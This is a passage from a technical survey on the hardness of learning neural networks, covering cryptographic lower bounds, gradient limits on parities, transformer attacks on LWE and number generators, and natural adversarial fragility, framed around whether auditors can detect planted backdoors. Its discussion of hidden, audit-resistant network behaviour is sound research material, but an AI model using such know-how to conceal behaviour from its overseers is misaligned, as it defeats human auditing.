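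CLWE adds noise before applying the wave, so the noise distorts each label by a small amount that depends on the input. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, had already given a similar proof for a single unit with a periodic activation such as a cosine. Their theorem assumed that an adversary could choose the label errors, within a small limit, so the difficulty might have come from the adversary. Li and colleagues add enough fresh Gaussian noise to every label to mask the distortion, so the labels look as if they carry ordinary random noise. They also match the wave exactly inside the chosen range, whereas the earlier work had only approximated it with ReLU units.

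The theorem shows average-case hardness over the secret direction w. CLWE chooses w at random, so the wave network is hard to learn for almost any w. But a network with randomly chosen weights would almost never have hundreds of units that all share one direction, so the theorem does not show that typical networks are hard to learn.

### How inputs, noise and depth matter

Hardness results for one hidden layer are much older if the inputs can follow any distribution. In 2006 Klivans and Sherstov showed, also from a lattice assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn to recognise inputs that satisfy several linear inequalities at once, a check that a one-hidden-layer network can perform. Their proof uses a distribution over binary strings chosen so that the examples fall where the inequalities encode a secret. This is not possible with Gaussian inputs, because the distribution is fixed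 and the designer can choose only the network.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn from Gaussian inputs even when the labels have no noise. They assumed that learning with rounding, a variant of learning with errors in which rounding replaces random noise, is hard. Under the same assumption, one hidden layer is enough for hardness if the inputs are uniformly random bits.

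The two-layer construction starts from a function of bits that is hard to learn and uses the sign of each Gaussian coordinate as a bit. ReLU units cannot compute a sign exactly, because their output has no jumps, so a coordinate very close to zero gives an ambiguous value. The network therefore includes a detector that suppresses the output when any coordinate is too close to zero. This conversion adds a hidden layer.

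The amount of label noise affects how hard a single periodic unit is to learn. Song and colleagues showed how to learn a cosine unit efficiently from only d + 1 examples when the noise is exponentially small. Each label gives γ(w·x) up to its sign and an unknown whole number of periods. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their projections onto w satisfy the same relation. This constrains the unknown whole numbers tightly enough for the LLL algorithm to find them, and solving a set of linear equations then gives w.

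The method is extremely fragile because it tolerates noise of only about e to the power −d³, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions, the labels must be accurate to more than 400,000 decimal places. Li and colleagues show that learning one-hidden-layer networks remains hard for noise much smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, under a correspondingly stronger lattice assumption. They leave open whether an equally fragile method could learn these networks when the noise is exponentially small. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so such a method would be of little use to an auditor.

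Some lower bounds need no cryptographic assumption but apply only to restricted learning methods. Statistical query methods, for example, use only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Chen and colleagues proved that no efficient statistical query method can learn all two-hidden-layer networks from Gaussian inputs. For one hidden layer, two groups had shown in 2020 that learning cannot be efficient with a narrower kind of query, which averages the label multiplied by some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared error uses averages of this kind, but the bounds do not always apply to training on individual examples.

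### Random weights with badly chosen inputs

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, proved that networks with random weights can be hard to learn for some input distributions. They drew the first-layer weights at random, for example from a Gaussian, and set every output weight to 1. The networks have no biases, and they clip the final output to lie between 0 and 1. No efficient learner can succeed on most of these networks if an adversary may choose the input distribution after seeing the weights. About log² n hidden units are enough for this result when the input has n coordinates.

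The proof gives a hard-to-learn network random weights by changing its inputs to compensate. Suppose one weight is an unknown sign s, either 1 or −1, that multiplies the input x. If we draw a Gaussian number g and divide the input by g, a weight of s·g gives the same product as before, because (s·g)·(x/g) = s·x. Since g is equally likely to be positive or negative, s·g has the same Gaussian distribution whichever sign s has, so whoever changes the inputs doesn't need to know s. The full proof uses a random matrix in the same way to make every weight in the first layer look random. The network then has typical weights, and the difficulty comes from the inputs.

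The underlying assumption is about logic puzzles like the 3SAT formulas that encode hidden inputs, but with K conditions in each clause instead of three. A random formula with very many clauses almost certainly has no solution. Daniely and Vardi assume that, for suitable K, no efficient method can tell these random formulas from ones that have a solution.

No common property of random weights can therefore make learning easy for every input distribution. If 90 per cent of random networks had such a property, an efficient method that relied on it would succeed on most random networks, which the theorem rules out. For some convolutional networks, which apply one set of weights to many separate patches of the input, the hard inputs can be no larger in norm than a typical Gaussian input, even when the weights have the scale that engineers commonly use at the start of training.

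The order of choices limits how far this result applies to real data. Photographs and sentences are not Gaussian, but nobody picks them to make a particular network hard to learn. Real data probably lies between Gaussian inputs and the adversary's inputs, and neither kind of theorem applies to it directly. Daniely and Vardi also leave open whether the clipping is necessary.

### When the weight vectors point in different directions

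With Gaussian inputs, the directions of the weight vectors can determine whether a network is hard or easy to learn. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) gives an efficient method for learning one-hidden-layer networks with biases when the weights are non-degenerate, which in the simplest case means that no weight vector is equal or very close to a weighted sum of the others.

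Awasthi and colleagues multiply each label by certain polynomials in the input and average over the examples. Each average is a sum with one contribution from each hidden unit, made up of products of that unit's weights taken in pairs, threes or larger groups. Pairs are not enough to identify the units. For instance, two equally strong units with weight vectors at right angles give the same pairwise averages however the two are rotated together within their plane. Larger groups remove this ambiguity, and a computer can then separate the sum into the individual weight vectors. A particular bias can make a unit's contribution vanish for one group size, so the method combines several sizes.

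This method fails on the wave network because the network's units share one weight vector, so there are no separate directions to find. The units' contributions also cancel almost completely. For an endless version of the wave at frequency 20, the average product of the output and the hidden projection is less than 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of examples.

Smoothed analysis tests whether this kind of degeneracy survives small random changes to the weights. An adversary chooses a network, a little random noise is added to every weight, and the learner has to succeed on most of the resulting networks. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, explain that the method of Awasthi and colleagues succeeds in this setting for one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, because the noise almost always makes the weights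 non-degenerate. For example, a wave network with 10,000 inputs and frequency 200 needs 4,802 units to cover projections from −6 to 6. Its weight vectors are all identical at first, but after the noise is added they almost certainly point in slightly different directions, and none is a weighted sum of the others.

The noise can be small enough that the output still looks like the original wave. The learner works by detecting slight differences between units, so it needs more examples and time as the noise shrinks. It is still efficient in the sense that these requirements grow only as a fixed power of one over the noise level, but that power could be too large to be practical. A designer who sets the weights exactly can eliminate these differences.

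Some networks are easy to learn even when their weight vectors are identical or nearly so. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed learning networks with positive output weights as an open problem, and the best method then available took more than polynomial time. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, reports an efficient method for such networks when they have no biases, with no condition on the directions of the weight vectors. The method allows random noise in the labels and produces a network with at most twice as many hidden units as the original. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) reports a similar result. Both papers date from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

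A network whose output weights are all positive cannot produce the wave. Along any line through the input space, each ramp can only bend upwards, and so can a sum of ramps with positive weights. A wave bends downwards at every peak, which requires negative output weights such as the −2 in the four-unit formula. If Zheng's theorem is correct, it also covers the random networks of Daniely and Vardi when their inputs are Gaussian and their outputs are unclipped. The same weights would then be easy to learn in that setting, although they are hard to learn with clipped outputs and badly chosen inputs.

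Gradient training can also learn many functions that depend on only a few directions in the input. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves this for one-hidden-layer networks trained one layer at a time on Gaussian inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d, which is close to the minimum for any method. A function that depends on few directions can still be hard to learn if its frequency is high. The wave depends on only one direction, but the hardness proof uses a frequency that grows with √d.

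### Deeper networks survive small changes

Somewhat deeper networks remain hard to learn even after small random changes to their weights. Daniely and colleagues prove this for networks with two hidden layers and a further ReLU on the output, with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. It follows that such networks can be hard to learn even when their weights are non-degenerate.

They assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator turns a short secret string of bits into a much longer string that looks random. A fixed public rule computes each bit of the longer string from only a few secret bits, perhaps five, and a public list specifies which five. In the hard network, the secret bits determine some of the second-layer weights. An input encodes a choice of five positions, and the output shows the rule's result for the secret bits in those positions. A learner that could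 predict the output for new choices could also distinguish the generator's bits from coin flips.

This network tolerates small changes because it works like a digital circuit, with a safety margin that the wave network lacks. In the original design, a unit in the layer that checks the rule receives an input of at most −1 when it should be off, and at least one unit receives an input of 2 or more when the check should succeed. The random changes shift these inputs by at most 1/2, so the units that matter stay on or off as intended. The changes do alter how strongly an active unit responds, but the final ReLU still turns the result into exactly zero.

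The proof covers only random changes that are small compared with the network's size, so larger ones might still make the network learnable. It also leaves open the case of two hidden layers without the final ReLU, though it covers the case of three.

Daniely and colleagues obtain a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, again with a ReLU on the output, by changing the inputs. Each input coordinate is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, with a little Gaussian noise added. Learning remains hard after small random changes to the weights, so the positive result for one hidden layer depends heavily on the inputs being Gaussian.

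The table shows which cases these results place as hard or easy to learn, as of October 2026. "Hard" means no efficient method exists if the stated assumption holds, and "easy" means someone has reported an efficient method with a proof.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Inputs | Label noise | Status | Source and assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any | Specially chosen bits | None | Hard | Klivans and Sherstov; lattices |
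| One | Any | Uniformly random bits | None | Hard | Chen and colleagues; learning with rounding |
| One | Any; more than about √(d log d) units | Gaussian | Small Gaussian | Hard | Li and colleagues; lattices |
| One | Any | Gaussian | None or exponentially small | Open | Song and colleagues solve the single cosine unit |
| One, clipped output | Most random weights | Chosen after the weights | None | Hard | Daniely and Vardi; random logic puzzles |
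| One | Non-degenerate, or any after small random changes | Gaussian | None | Easy | Awasthi and colleagues |
| One | Positive output weights, no biases | Gaussian | Random, finite variance | Easy, if the new proof holds | Zheng |
| One, ReLU on output | Any, after small random changes | Bits plus small Gaussian noise | None | Hard | Daniely and colleagues; local pseudorandom generators |
| Two | Any | Gaussian | None | Hard | Chen and colleagues; learning with rounding |
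| Two, ReLU on output | Any, after small random changes | Gaussian | None | Hard | Daniely and colleagues; local pseudorandom generators |

### What changes when the auditor has more than examples

All these hardness results assume that the learner sees only examples. An auditor usually has the weights, and for the wave network that makes the problem trivial. Its first layer consists of hundreds of copies of the same vector, which points in the secret direction. The auditor can plot the output along this direction and see everything the network does.

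A network that is easy to learn can still be hard to audit, because most of these theorems measure success by average error, which a rare behaviour hardly affects. For the network with a narrow bump between 6 and 6.02, a learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of less than one in nine billion, yet it misses the only thing the network does. Awasthi and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the examples determine the weights, which would in principle expose the bump. But the bump's units are active so rarely that an auditor would need billions of examples to notice them. Learnability is more directly useful to a defender who checks individual inputs at run time than to an auditor.

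An auditor who can't see the weights gains a large advantage from choosing the inputs when the network has one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues report that earlier work found an efficient method for learning any one-hidden-layer ReLU network from chosen queries. In the wave network, for example, the output changes linearly near almost any input within the network's range, and its slope in each coordinate is proportional to that coordinate of w. In 100 dimensions, the auditor can query one input, change each coordinate slightly in turn, and work out the secret direction from the 101 answers. If the answers are noisy, the auditor can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging.

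This advantage does not extend to networks of every depth. Chen and colleagues prove that if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, some networks with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn even when the learner can query any input. Nobody knows the smallest depth at which such networks exist. Modern AI systems have many hidden layers, so an outside auditor who can only send queries cannot rely on the one-hidden-layer method.

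## Could gradient training arrive at a cryptographic structure on its own?

Gradient training almost certainly cannot produce a network that matches a cryptographically hard function from examples of that function alone. If it could, it would be the kind of efficient learning method that the hardness theorems rule out. But training data sometimes contain more than examples, and they never determine a network's behaviour on every input, so training might still leave something in a network that auditors cannot find.

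### Training as a learning method

Any efficient learner that beats a constant guess on wave networks would break the lattice assumption behind CLWE. Gradient training would be such a learner if it could reliably use examples of the wave to produce a new network that predicts it. The new network's size and design don't matter, because the theorem concerns only how well a learner predicts.

The argument extends to ciphers and many other functions that a computer can evaluate quickly, since networks of moderate size can compute them all. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, point out that training would learn all of these functions if it always found the weights with the lowest error. Learning them all is impossible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Finding weights that fit a set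 of examples is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, and even when a network of the same size produced the labels.

The argument does not rule out an impossibly long run that tries every secret direction, or a single run that succeeds by luck. The proof for one-hidden-layer networks also leaves open the case of noiseless labels, but a stricter limit on gradient training applies even without noise.

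### What a gradient can detect

The standard example is parity, a function that outputs whether an odd number of a chosen set of input bits are ones. With 50 input bits, there are 19,600 parities of 3 bits and about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ parities of 25 bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that has identified 24 of the 25 bits correctly and one wrongly predicts no better than a coin flip, and its score doesn't show that it is close.

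Gradients have the same problem. For squared error, the gradient for one weight is the average of the network's error multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight. The sensitivity doesn't depend on the target function, so the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the sensitivity. Different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes, so the sensitivity's squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its average square, G². Averaged over N candidate parities, the squared correlation is therefore at most G²/N. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this bound for networks of any design.

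For parities of 3 bits out of 50, the typical signal is at most about 1/140 of G. For 25 bits, it is at most about 1/11,000,000 of G, which is close to the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Training also estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, and the random error in that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Very roughly, reducing this error to the size of the signal takes a batch of 20,000 examples for 3 bits and 10¹⁴ for 25 bits.

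The same thing happens with periodic functions of Gaussian inputs, such as the wave. Shamir proved that the difference between the gradients for different secret directions shrinks exponentially as the dimension and frequency grow.

Other methods can learn some functions that gradient training cannot. Each example of a parity gives one linear equation about which bits it uses, so a computer can usually identify a parity of 50 bits by solving the equations from slightly more than 50 accurate examples. The lattice method of Song and colleagues learns cosine units from almost perfectly accurate labels in cases where gradient methods provably fail. Gradient training can therefore fail to learn functions that are not cryptographically hard. Parity becomes a candidate for cryptographic hardness only when random noise flips a small share of the labels, which makes some of the equations wrong.

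### Parities that training learns

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of its d input bits. The network had 10d hidden units, more than enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy fell as d increased, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The difficulty came from not knowing which bits mattered. If the designer knows in advance that the target is the parity of all the bits, a suitable network can learn it.

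Training works much better when the parity uses only a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tried parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits out of 10, 20 and 30, with fifteen network designs and many batch sizes, loss functions and kinds of random starting weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The successful runs took at most 100,000 steps.

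The two experiments are consistent. There are 27,405 parities that use exactly 4 of 30 bits, but about a billion that use any number of them, and a random one of these usually involves about 15 bits. Barak and colleagues found that when k of n bits are relevant, the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the minimum for any statistical query method. The growth became steeper for larger n, so these small cases may make training look more capable than it is.

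To explain how training finds the right bits, Barak and colleagues analyse a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. Suppose the input has 51 bits, written as +1 and −1, and the label is the product of four of them. The unit is on when most inputs are +1. With a simple loss that rewards agreement with the label, the gradient for each weight depends on the label multiplied by that weight's input. If that input is one of the four, it cancels its own copy in the label and leaves a product of three bits. Otherwise, it gives a product of five.

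A majority vote is more strongly correlated with a product of three of its bits than with a product of five. In this example, the gradients are about 0.0011 in size for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the others, and a few million examples would be enough to detect the difference. If the parity used 24 bits, both gradients would be smaller than three billionths, and measuring them would take more than 10¹⁶ examples.

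The experiments gave further evidence that training does not find the solution by luck. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million training runs did. For most networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, although the weights had been moving towards the solution throughout.

### A parity made of ramps

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, carried parity over to one-hidden-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Apart from a scaling factor, their smallest ReLU example is:

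f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At (3, 1) the output is 4 − 2 = 2, and at (−3, 1) it is 2 − 4 = −2. Reversing the sign of either input reverses the sign of the output. The general version picks k of the n inputs and uses 2ᵏ hidden units, one for each combination of signs. Two such networks that use different sets of inputs are uncorrelated, just as two different parities are. If k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the networks stay moderate in size while the number of possible networks grows faster than any fixed power of n.

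Goel and colleagues prove that gradient descent on squared error cannot learn every one of these networks in polynomial time, no matter which network it trains. The result is a statistical query bound, in which each gradient is an approximate average over the whole distribution. For classification, they prove a stronger result that covers any efficiently computable loss function.

They also ran a small experiment with 14 inputs. The target network had 256 ReLU units, corresponding to eight relevant inputs and 3,003 possible choices of them. They trained a network with 1,280 units on 6,000 examples. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its error on new inputs stayed high. It had 20,481 adjustable weights, over three times the number of examples, so it had ample room to memorise them. More data might have helped. Anyone who knew the form of the target could have tested all 3,003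 choices quickly. The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test how far the limit extends.

### Starting networks built to learn

Ordinary training uses small batches, and a single example can reveal details that disappear in an average. Goel and colleagues explain that their result therefore does not cover stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and that an unconditional proof of this kind for SGD would also prove P ≠ NP.

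SGD can learn anything that an efficient method can learn from examples, if someone designs the starting network for the purpose. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove this for training on one example at a time. The designer chooses a learning algorithm and writes its calculations into the network as a circuit. Each gradient step stores what the algorithm needs in certain weights, and the circuit uses them at the next step. The designer doesn't need to know the function that the network will learn, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise in every step. It can learn parities, for example, though that requires more than one hidden layer. But training that uses full gradients with even a tiny amount of noise cannot learn parities efficiently from any starting network.

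Abbe and colleagues later showed that larger batches also work if the gradients are precise enough. In a batch of 512 examples, one example changes the average by only about 1/512, so the arithmetic must be able to represent a change that small. For gradients between −1 and 1, their proof requires the batch size multiplied by the rounding step to be less than 1/8, so a batch of 512 needs a rounding step smaller than 1/4,096. With a coarser step of 1/256, the proof covers only batches of fewer than 32 examples. At that precision, once the batch is much larger than 256², or about 65,000, training can do no more than a statistical query method.

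These results show only that limits specific to averages, such as the one on parity, can disappear under special conditions. The main argument against learning cryptographic functions still holds, because the algorithm that training imitates is itself efficient and so cannot learn a function that is hard for every efficient algorithm. Anyone able to prepare such an elaborate starting network could also plant a hidden behaviour in it directly. As Abbe and Sandon note, a designer who already knows a function can set the weights to compute it.

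Random starting weights do not help in this way. Abbe and Sandon argue that random weights treat all input positions alike, so if training on full gradients with a little noise fails on a random parity, it also fails on a typical fixed one. They conjecture that SGD from random weights also fails whenever the target has almost no correlation with a random network. However, engineers often start from a network already trained on something else, and such a network is neither random nor designed to imitate an algorithm.

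### When the data contain more than examples

Real training data can be much more informative than the input-output pairs in the hardness theorems. If a dataset includes the wave's secret direction, or a cipher's source code and key, the learner doesn't have to infer them. Worked examples that show each intermediate step can also make an infeasible learning problem tractable by breaking it into easy steps.

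Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed how much intermediate answers help. Each input was a group of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. They trained one set of networks on this label alone for 20,000 steps, and another set for only 2,500 steps with additional labels for the slope of each line. The second set learned much faster, and the gap grew rapidly with k until the first set made no visible progress.

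Training on rich data could therefore produce a network that carries out cryptographic calculations. For instance, a model trained on text explaining digital signatures might learn to check simple ones, because the text shows the steps and training rewards predicting them correctly. A backdoor would also require the network to use the result of the check to change some unrelated behaviour, which ordinary training examples would not reward.

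### Networks trained on number generators and lattice problems

Researchers have also trained networks directly on tasks from cryptography and related fields. One family of tasks uses pseudorandom number generators, which are fixed rules whose outputs look random. In a linear congruential generator, each number comes from the previous one:

next = (a × current + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence from 1 runs 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. Such a rule can be written into a network by hand. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) describes weights that make a transformer, the design behind most language models, simulate this generator and another called the Mersenne Twister. This doesn't show whether training can find suitable weights.

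Gradient training can learn the structure of small pseudorandom number generators. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) tests transformers on linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the previous one, x, as (ax + c) mod m. It finds that a sequence's period, the number of steps before it repeats, strongly affects how hard it is to predict. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) uses permuted congruential generators, which also scramble the bits of each number and hide some of them. The transformers learned to predict sequences whose values of a and c had not appeared in training. In a simpler version with m = 2¹⁶, a model that saw only one bit of each number predicted the next bit with 95 per cent accuracy after 256 numbers.

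The difficulty grew quickly with m. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the model had to see about ½√m numbers from the sequence, or 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest size tested. When m was 2²⁰ or larger, training directly on the target generator failed within the allotted 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli succeeded only by starting from a network that had already learned a smaller generator and mixing in some of its sequences early in training.

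This is some evidence that training can learn more when it starts from a previously trained network, but real cryptography is still out of reach. The NumPy programming library uses a generator of this family with m = 2¹²⁸, and even that generator is not designed for cryptographic security. If the same trend continued, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers as input before it could predict the next one.

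Other researchers have trained transformers on learning with errors (LWE), the whole-number relative of CLWE. Many newer encryption systems rely on LWE. The secret is a list of whole numbers. Each example pairs a random list with a number, which is computed by multiplying the list by the secret, adding a small error, and keeping the remainder after division by q. Suppose q is 17, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the random list is (15, 4, 9). The product is 15 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 24. An error of −1 changes it to 23, which leaves a remainder of 6.

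SALSA, an attack Wenger and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer to predict the last number from the random list and then uses the trained model to recover the secret. It works when the secret's numbers are small and mostly zero. Later versions first simplify the examples with conventional lattice methods, so they can recover secrets with more non-zero entries. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) used 400 million synthetic examples to study how recovery depends on the amount and repetition of training data. It reports that one limit on these attacks is how well the model learns multiplication with remainders. Training has therefore solved restricted forms of the problem, often with help from other algorithms.

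These attacks also show that when training does find a secret, it may be easy to extract. According to *NoMod* (2025), a paper on a different attack, one later version of SALSA recovers bits of the secret from the transformer's attention maps, which record how strongly the model links different parts of its input and output. But the attackers knew what kind of secret to look for, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

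### Behaviour that the examples leave open

The learning argument concerns the function that the training examples describe. An auditor often worries about what the network does on other inputs, which the training error does not constrain. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the network matched nearly all its training labels but was wrong elsewhere. Its outputs on new inputs depended on the starting weights, the network's design and the path that training took. The theorems do not limit how complicated the behaviour on those inputs can be.

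Gradient training is still very unlikely to reproduce a designed backdoor by accident. No gradient would push the network towards building a signature check that its training examples never trigger, and it is implausible that one would arise by chance. Barak and colleagues estimate that the probability that random starting weights lie close to the solution for a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits, and a signature check is much more elaborate than a parity of three bits.

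But bad inputs can be hard to find even if training has not learned a cryptographic mechanism. One example is the hidden pairs of inputs in the random compressing matrices of Bogdanov and colleagues. Training did not have to learn these pairs, so the difficulty of learning hard functions does not rule them out. However, the proof covers only layers that keep their random weights.

### Structure that is only moderately hard to find

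An auditor can fail on a problem that theorists would call easy. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ parities of 6 bits out of 1,000, but searching them all counts as efficient in theory because their number grows as a fixed power of the input size. A company with a very large training budget might be able to find such a rule, while an outside auditor with a small fraction of that budget could not find it by searching. The theorems don't apply to this difference in resources.

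Access to the weights may help the auditor here, because training on sparse parities strengthens the weights attached to the relevant bits. Those bits can then stand out in the first layer even when the network's outputs look random. In the planted constructions, by contrast, the designers choose the weights so that no direction stands out. It is harder to say whether training leaves equally clear traces in larger networks, because most of their tasks do not depend on a short list of inputs.

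The results of the generator experiments are mixed. Tao and Barkeshli found that their model grouped numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary digits, and that its middle layers separated sequences from different generators. Accuracy also jumped after the model had seen certain powers of two, which suggests it was using repeating patterns in individual bits. But they did not identify the exact patterns, even though they knew the rule behind every sequence and the model had only four layers.

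## What do trained networks contain that an adversary might have planted?

Ordinary gradient training can produce networks with weaknesses that resemble planted backdoors, even when nobody has tampered with the data or the weights. Theorists have proved that, for some kinds of data, successful training always produces such weaknesses. Researchers have also found small patches and single words that change normally trained models' answers on most inputs. These natural weaknesses are usually much easier to find than cryptographic ones, although researchers can't tell from a search how many they have missed.

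### Two networks that fit the same data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. A network is robust if only large changes cause a misclassification. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple case in which two networks agree on every training example but differ greatly in robustness.

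Suppose there are 10,000 input coordinates and 10,000 training examples. Example i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples have the label +1 and the rest have −1. Both networks have one hidden unit per coordinate, with output weight +1 for the first 5,000 units and −1 for the rest. The sign of the output is the predicted label. In the robust network, unit i computes ReLU(xᵢ/50 − 1). In the fragile network, it computes ReLU(xᵢ/100). Only one unit is active on each training example, and both networks output exactly that example's label.

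Adding 0.04 to each of the last 5,000 coordinates of the first example flips its label in the fragile network. Each of 5,000 negative units switches on slightly and outputs 0.0004. Together they subtract 2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. The change has length 2.8, compared with 100 for the example itself. The same change has no effect in the robust network, because each negative unit stays off until its coordinate passes 50. Flipping a label there takes a change of length at least 50.

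### Why training leads to fragile networks

With the usual classification losses, training keeps enlarging the weights even after the network has classified every example correctly, because larger outputs lower the loss further. But the ratios between the weights converge. Vardi and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that these ratios approach those of weights satisfying the KKT conditions for the problem of making the weights as small as possible while keeping every training output at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The best solution to this problem satisfies the KKT conditions, but some others can too.

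The fragile network does better on this problem than the robust one. Its first-layer weights are half as large, and it has no biases. In the robust network, biases of −1 kept the other units safely switched off.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every one-hidden-layer ReLU network satisfying the KKT conditions is fragile if the data meet three requirements. Every input must have length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Each label must apply to at least a fixed share c of the examples. The inputs must also be nearly perpendicular to each other, meaning that there are at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) examples, where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs.

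Under these conditions, a single vector z flips the label of every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. For m examples, its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If the inputs are almost exactly perpendicular and m grows in proportion to d, this length doesn't grow with d. Yet a robust network exists for the same data. If no dot product exceeds d/2, for instance, a network with one hidden unit per example classifies every example correctly, and flipping any label takes a change longer than √d/8.

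The KKT conditions also explain what z is. They require the weight vector of each hidden unit j to be a weighted sum of training examples:

wⱼ = aⱼ(λ₁y₁s₁ⱼx₁ + … + λₘyₘsₘⱼxₘ)

Here aⱼ is the unit's output weight, yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and λᵢ is nonnegative. The factor sᵢⱼ is 1 if the unit is on for that example, 0 if it is off, and can be anything from 0 to 1 exactly at the boundary. The vector z is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, multiplied by a scaling factor. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, moving against z lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. Each effect may be small, but they all push the output down.

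The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, provided training reaches a low enough loss. Since z depends only on the data, the same vector works on every network that training could approach. Someone with the training set could calculate the direction of z without seeing the network.

The theorem covers only robustness on the training examples, after endless training with infinitely small steps, and it allows few examples. In 10,000 dimensions, it covers at most 3,333 examples if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, and only about a dozen if they are random. The illustration above has too many examples for the theorem to apply even with perpendicular inputs.

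Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with larger datasets, using up to d¹·⁵ random inputs with d coordinates each, for d from 100 to 1,000 (about 31,600 inputs when d is 1,000). In every case, a change much shorter than √d along a single direction flipped the classification of every example whose output was within 10 per cent of the smallest margin. These examples made up at least 92 per cent of the data. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But they trained the networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, using a steadily increasing learning rate, so the experiments test the theorem's limiting case better than they test ordinary practice.

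### Accurate on new data and still fragile

The labels in those experiments were random, so the networks could only memorise the examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study data with a real pattern in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. The inputs form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all the examples in a cluster have the same label. The number of clusters must be small enough for them to stay well separated.

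Networks that satisfy the KKT conditions classify new examples accurately once the training set contains about k(ln d)² examples. This is close to the minimum, because no method can learn about a cluster it has never seen. The networks stay accurate even with far more weights than examples. But if each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, one vector of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips the label of almost every new example.

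Robust classifiers exist for the same data. Frei and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per cluster that does the task equally well and withstands input changes of length √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is robust. The trained network is fragile because it responds to all k cluster directions at once, much as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can make a small change in each direction and the effects add up.

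The theorems about KKT conditions give little information about how quickly training reaches them, and convergence can be very slow. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead follow gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They start from small random weights, train only the first layer, and assume exactly perpendicular cluster centres. They prove that each unit's weight vector approaches an average of cluster centres, which makes the network fragile.

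The problem provably disappears if the labels identify each example's cluster rather than just its class. The hidden units then learn separate clusters, and the resulting classifier is as robust as possible up to a constant factor. Experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and small photographs also showed averaging, and more detailed labels improved robustness.

Here the harmful direction follows directly from the data, and training makes it prominent in the weights. In the planted constructions, someone inserts a secret direction that no efficient test can find. The network here has a serious weakness, but these theorems give no reason to think it is computationally hard to find.

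### Triggers in normally trained models

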